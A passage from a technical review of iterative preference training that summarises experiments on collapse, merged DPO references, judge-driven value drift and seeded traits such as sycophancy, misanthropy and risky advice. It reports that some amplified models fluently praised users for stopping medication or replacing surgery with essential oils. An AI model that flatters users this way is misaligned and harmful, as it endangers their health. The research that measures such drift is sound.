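where $d$ is the largest number of other answers against which any answer wins or loses more often than it ties. This is reassuring for a short menu of options but says little about text. At $\beta = 0.1$ with a fixed reference, 100 such rivals would require more than 99.6% outside samples.

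The experiments used human ratings but no language model. The researchers took sets of four answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. For each pair of answers, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. Of 7,497 sets, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained cycles. The researchers then applied the update formulas for up to 3,000 rounds.

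Stronger updates and more current samples made the cyclic cases oscillate more. In the DPO version, refreshing the reference had little effect on the oscillations. In the strongly transitive cases, refreshing the reference and using a smaller $\beta$ reduced the variety of the final answers. The share of current samples mattered much less, and raising it increased the final variety slightly on average, contrary to the paper's general advice that more current samples speed up collapse. With only two possible answers, the source of the samples has no effect, because the gap between the two answers' average win rates is the same for any mixture.

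Cycles were rare, even though picking a quality at random for each pair makes them more likely, and few developers run enough rounds to complete one. In ordinary preference training, collapse toward one kind of answer is a more realistic danger than cycling, and the choice of reference limits it more than the share of outside samples does.

### Merging earlier models into the reference

A developer can also compromise between the original reference and the newest one by averaging several models. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build each round's reference from the weights of the models produced so far:

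$$\theta_{\text{ref}}=\sum_t a_t\,\theta_t,\qquad a_t\ge 0,\qquad \sum_t a_t=1.$$

A short training run sets the coefficients $a_t$ while the models stay frozen. It rewards combinations that give the chosen answers a higher probability than the rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the weight over several models.

Under ideal updates, even a plain average of the weights would slow the loop a lot. If averaging weights has roughly the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, and the average includes the starting model, the accumulated exponent grows as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ instead of $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$. An answer that starts at 10% would then reach 52% after five rounds instead of 94%, and it would need 83 rounds to reach 94%. This sum has no upper limit, so averaging delays the collapse but doesn't rule it out.

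Fu and Xue tested their method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds. A reward model ranked the new answers, and the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

| Labels flipped | Previous model as reference, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Round 3 |
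|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate on the main test fell by 1.8 points in the third round when the previous model was the reference. That drop is barely larger than the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts, but on prompts from a different dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. In the third round on the main test, the win rate was 63.7% with a plain average of the models and 68.4% with the learned coefficients.

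The paper attributes the gain to errors from noisy labels building up less. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging also added nearly 7 points when no labels were flipped. The reward model's mistakes may have built up in a similar way, or the learned coefficients may have selected better models.

More seriously, the experiments include no run that keeps the original model as a fixed reference. Merging clearly did better than fully refreshing the reference, but never refreshing it might also have avoided the decline. When most labels were wrong, merging only slowed the damage.

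### Predicting how a judge changes a value

The formulas assume that the rewards and the ideal updates are known. In a small independent experiment in 2026, a researcher instead measured real training runs, using ideas from the study of selective breeding. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to have an unusual value, either a preference for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code, and then put them through short loops with a judge.

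In each round, there were six candidate answers to every prompt. The judge compared each one with an alternative answer and kept its top two, and the model trained on those by imitation. The researcher then measured the value again on separate prompts. For the gambling models, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For the others, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure their self-described coding habits were.

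Two measurements from the candidates predict the change:

- **Spread** is the standard deviation of the candidates' value scores. It is zero if all six answers choose the gamble.
- **Agreement** is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value scores. It is positive if the judge tends to prefer riskier answers, negative if it tends to prefer safer ones and zero if its choices have nothing to do with risk.

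The predicted difference between the kept answers and the whole pool is spread times agreement. If half the answers in the pool choose the gamble, the spread is 0.5, and an agreement of 0.4 should raise the share among the kept answers to about 70%. The formula works without a scaling factor partly because, when scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six answers average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1. If the judge kept only one answer in a hundred, the formula would need a larger factor.

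Across 367 rounds, this product explained 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the pool. The model then moved close to the average of the answers it trained on. Over 340 rounds, predicting that the model would match that average gave a typical error of 0.081 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

First-round measurements also predicted the final values of whole runs. Applying the rule repeatedly with the initial spread, agreement and mix of candidates gave a typical error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Most of the change happened in the first few rounds. With realistic noise added, forecast ranges meant to contain 80% of the final values contained 89%.

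Agreement was the weak point of the forecasts. It depends on the answers the judge sees, and training changes those answers. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, agreement drifted, which pushed some values up and others down. Forecasts made from the first round could not account for this.

### Seeded traits without a judge

The breeding rule predicts no change on average when nothing selects among a model's answers, because the training set then has the same average as the model's output. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests that case, although its purpose was to find out whether a trait grows stronger when each model trains on the previous model's output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.)

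They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

- **Bliss**, a mystical and emotional tone
- **Misalignment**, in the form of risky financial advice
- **Hopelessness**
- **Luck**, a superstitious optimism
- **Sycophancy**
- **Misanthropy**
- **Pessimism about NVIDIA's stock**

GPT-4o-mini then scored each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score rose at least 15 points above the first seeded model's.

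In two of the three kinds of training, each cycle fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's text, so a trait could pass from one model to the next only through that text. One kind used answers to requests for advice, and the other used free-form documents. Traits mostly stayed level or faded. With documents, the trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs.

The exceptions in the chat setting depended on small details of the setup. The luck trait grew in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made a trait last longer but did not strengthen it. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in another test it lasted at least 20 cycles.

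Roe and colleagues also repeated settings that had amplified the trait in the chat experiments. When they reused the same seeded model but changed the later random seeds, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait again. When they retrained the seeded model too, only 1 of 170 did.

Many of the amplified models became too incoherent to be useful. The lucky model ended up writing strings of emojis, and a hopeless one repeated apologies. The paper describes this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice it. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because some amplified models kept writing fluently while praising users for stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

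Together, the two experiments suggest that the judge moves a model's values more than repeated self-training does. Both include Qwen3-4B models trained to imitate their own answers. When a judge selected the answers, the values typically moved by 0.43 over a run, on a scale from 0 to 1, but they mostly held or faded without selection. The comparison is indirect because the traits, prompts and amounts of data differed, and the self-trained models restarted from the original weights each cycle.

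### When the newest model always wins

Traits did grow in the third kind of training, which used DPO. In every pair, the chosen answer came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected answer came from the original model, with no judge comparing them. This simulates users who consistently prefer the latest version of a product.

Roe and colleagues continued training from the previous model's weights and also used that model as the reference. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, luck grew or held steady in most settings, with $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4 and 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all.

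Early tests would have missed the problem in the luck and bliss runs, because the first models scored about the same as the original and the trait appeared only in later cycles. Coherence scores also stayed fairly high in most runs, although the sentences became much shorter. The lucky models initially became less predictable on a sampling measure, so they were not just repeating one response.

When each cycle restarted from the original model, amplification mostly disappeared. It occurred only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. The researchers therefore suggest limiting how many DPO cycles build on one another. This would be a drawback for a developer who wants improvements to accumulate across cycles.

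The ideal formula does not predict this contrast. By Pan and colleagues' ratio formula, the two versions give

$$\pi_j\propto \pi_{j-1}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_j\propto \pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A new round can continue from the previous model or restart from the original. If an answer has become twice as common relative to the alternatives as it was in the original model, one more ideal round at $\beta = 0.1$ would make it 2,048 times as common as it was originally if training continues from the previous model, and 1,024 times if it restarts.

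The difference probably arose because the updates were small. In the main runs, each cycle made one pass over at most 160 pairs, which changes a model only slightly. These changes accumulate when training continues from the latest weights but are lost when it restarts. The experiment changed the starting weights and the reference together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Training from the latest weights with the original model as a fixed reference would separate their effects, and it is also the combination best supported by theory for limiting drift.

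Carrying the weights forward isn't enough on its own to amplify a trait. When the researchers trained one model continuously on its own documents, they found no clear amplification. When they repeated chat experiments in which hopelessness had amplified, it amplified again in 16 of 30 runs that continued from the latest weights and 20 of 30 that restarted. DPO gives the changes a direction, because every pair rewards the model for being less like its older self. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original model, so a small difference between successive models was evidently enough.

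### Adding base-model answers to the loop

In these DPO runs, using samples from the starting model increased the measured drift. The samples were always on the rejected side, so training pushed the model away from them. Ranking them on their merits would remove that automatic push, but a judge that prefers the trait could still push the model toward it.

In the loop with a judge, one value had stopped changing because the model's answers were nearly all alike. Adding base-model answers to the candidates made them varied again, and selection then moved the value in the direction the judge favored. In another run, a value near the top of its scale began to fall after the researcher replaced the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer. Each result comes from a single experiment.

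The breeding rule suggests what would happen more generally, though the numbers here are calculated from that rule, not measured. Suppose the current model gambles in 90% of its answers and the base model in 40%. If two of the six candidates come from the base model, the pool's average falls to 73% and its spread rises from 0.30 to 0.44. Selection then moves the gambling rate from this lower starting point.

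| Judge's agreement with gambling | Next value, own answers only | Next value, two base-model answers added |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 99% | 87% |
| 0 | 90% | 73% |
| −0.3 | 81% | 60% |

If the judge favors caution, the lower average and the greater spread both help. If it favors gambling, the greater spread gives it more varied samples to choose from, but not enough to offset the pull toward the base model. If it is indifferent to risk, only the base samples move the value. Base samples therefore steer a model best when the base model already behaves more as the judge prefers than the trained model does, for example when training has introduced a fault that the base model lacks.

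The calculation keeps agreement constant, which may be its least realistic assumption. Base models often write clumsy answers, and a judge may reject them for that reason. If those answers are also the cautious ones, the judge's choices will favor gambling even though the judge has no preference about risk. Agreement would rise because of who wrote the answers, much as it does when DPO picks up differences between two writers. A developer can check for this before training by comparing agreement among the current model's answers with agreement in the mixed pool.

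Without a judge, base-model answers could only pull the value back. In the imitation experiments, mixing some into each cycle should make a seeded trait fade faster, because the training text would contain less of it. Roe and colleagues did not test this, but they propose a related experiment for continual DPO that alternates preference updates with fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset. They suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model may not prevent slow drift in broad habits, especially when the reference model also changes.
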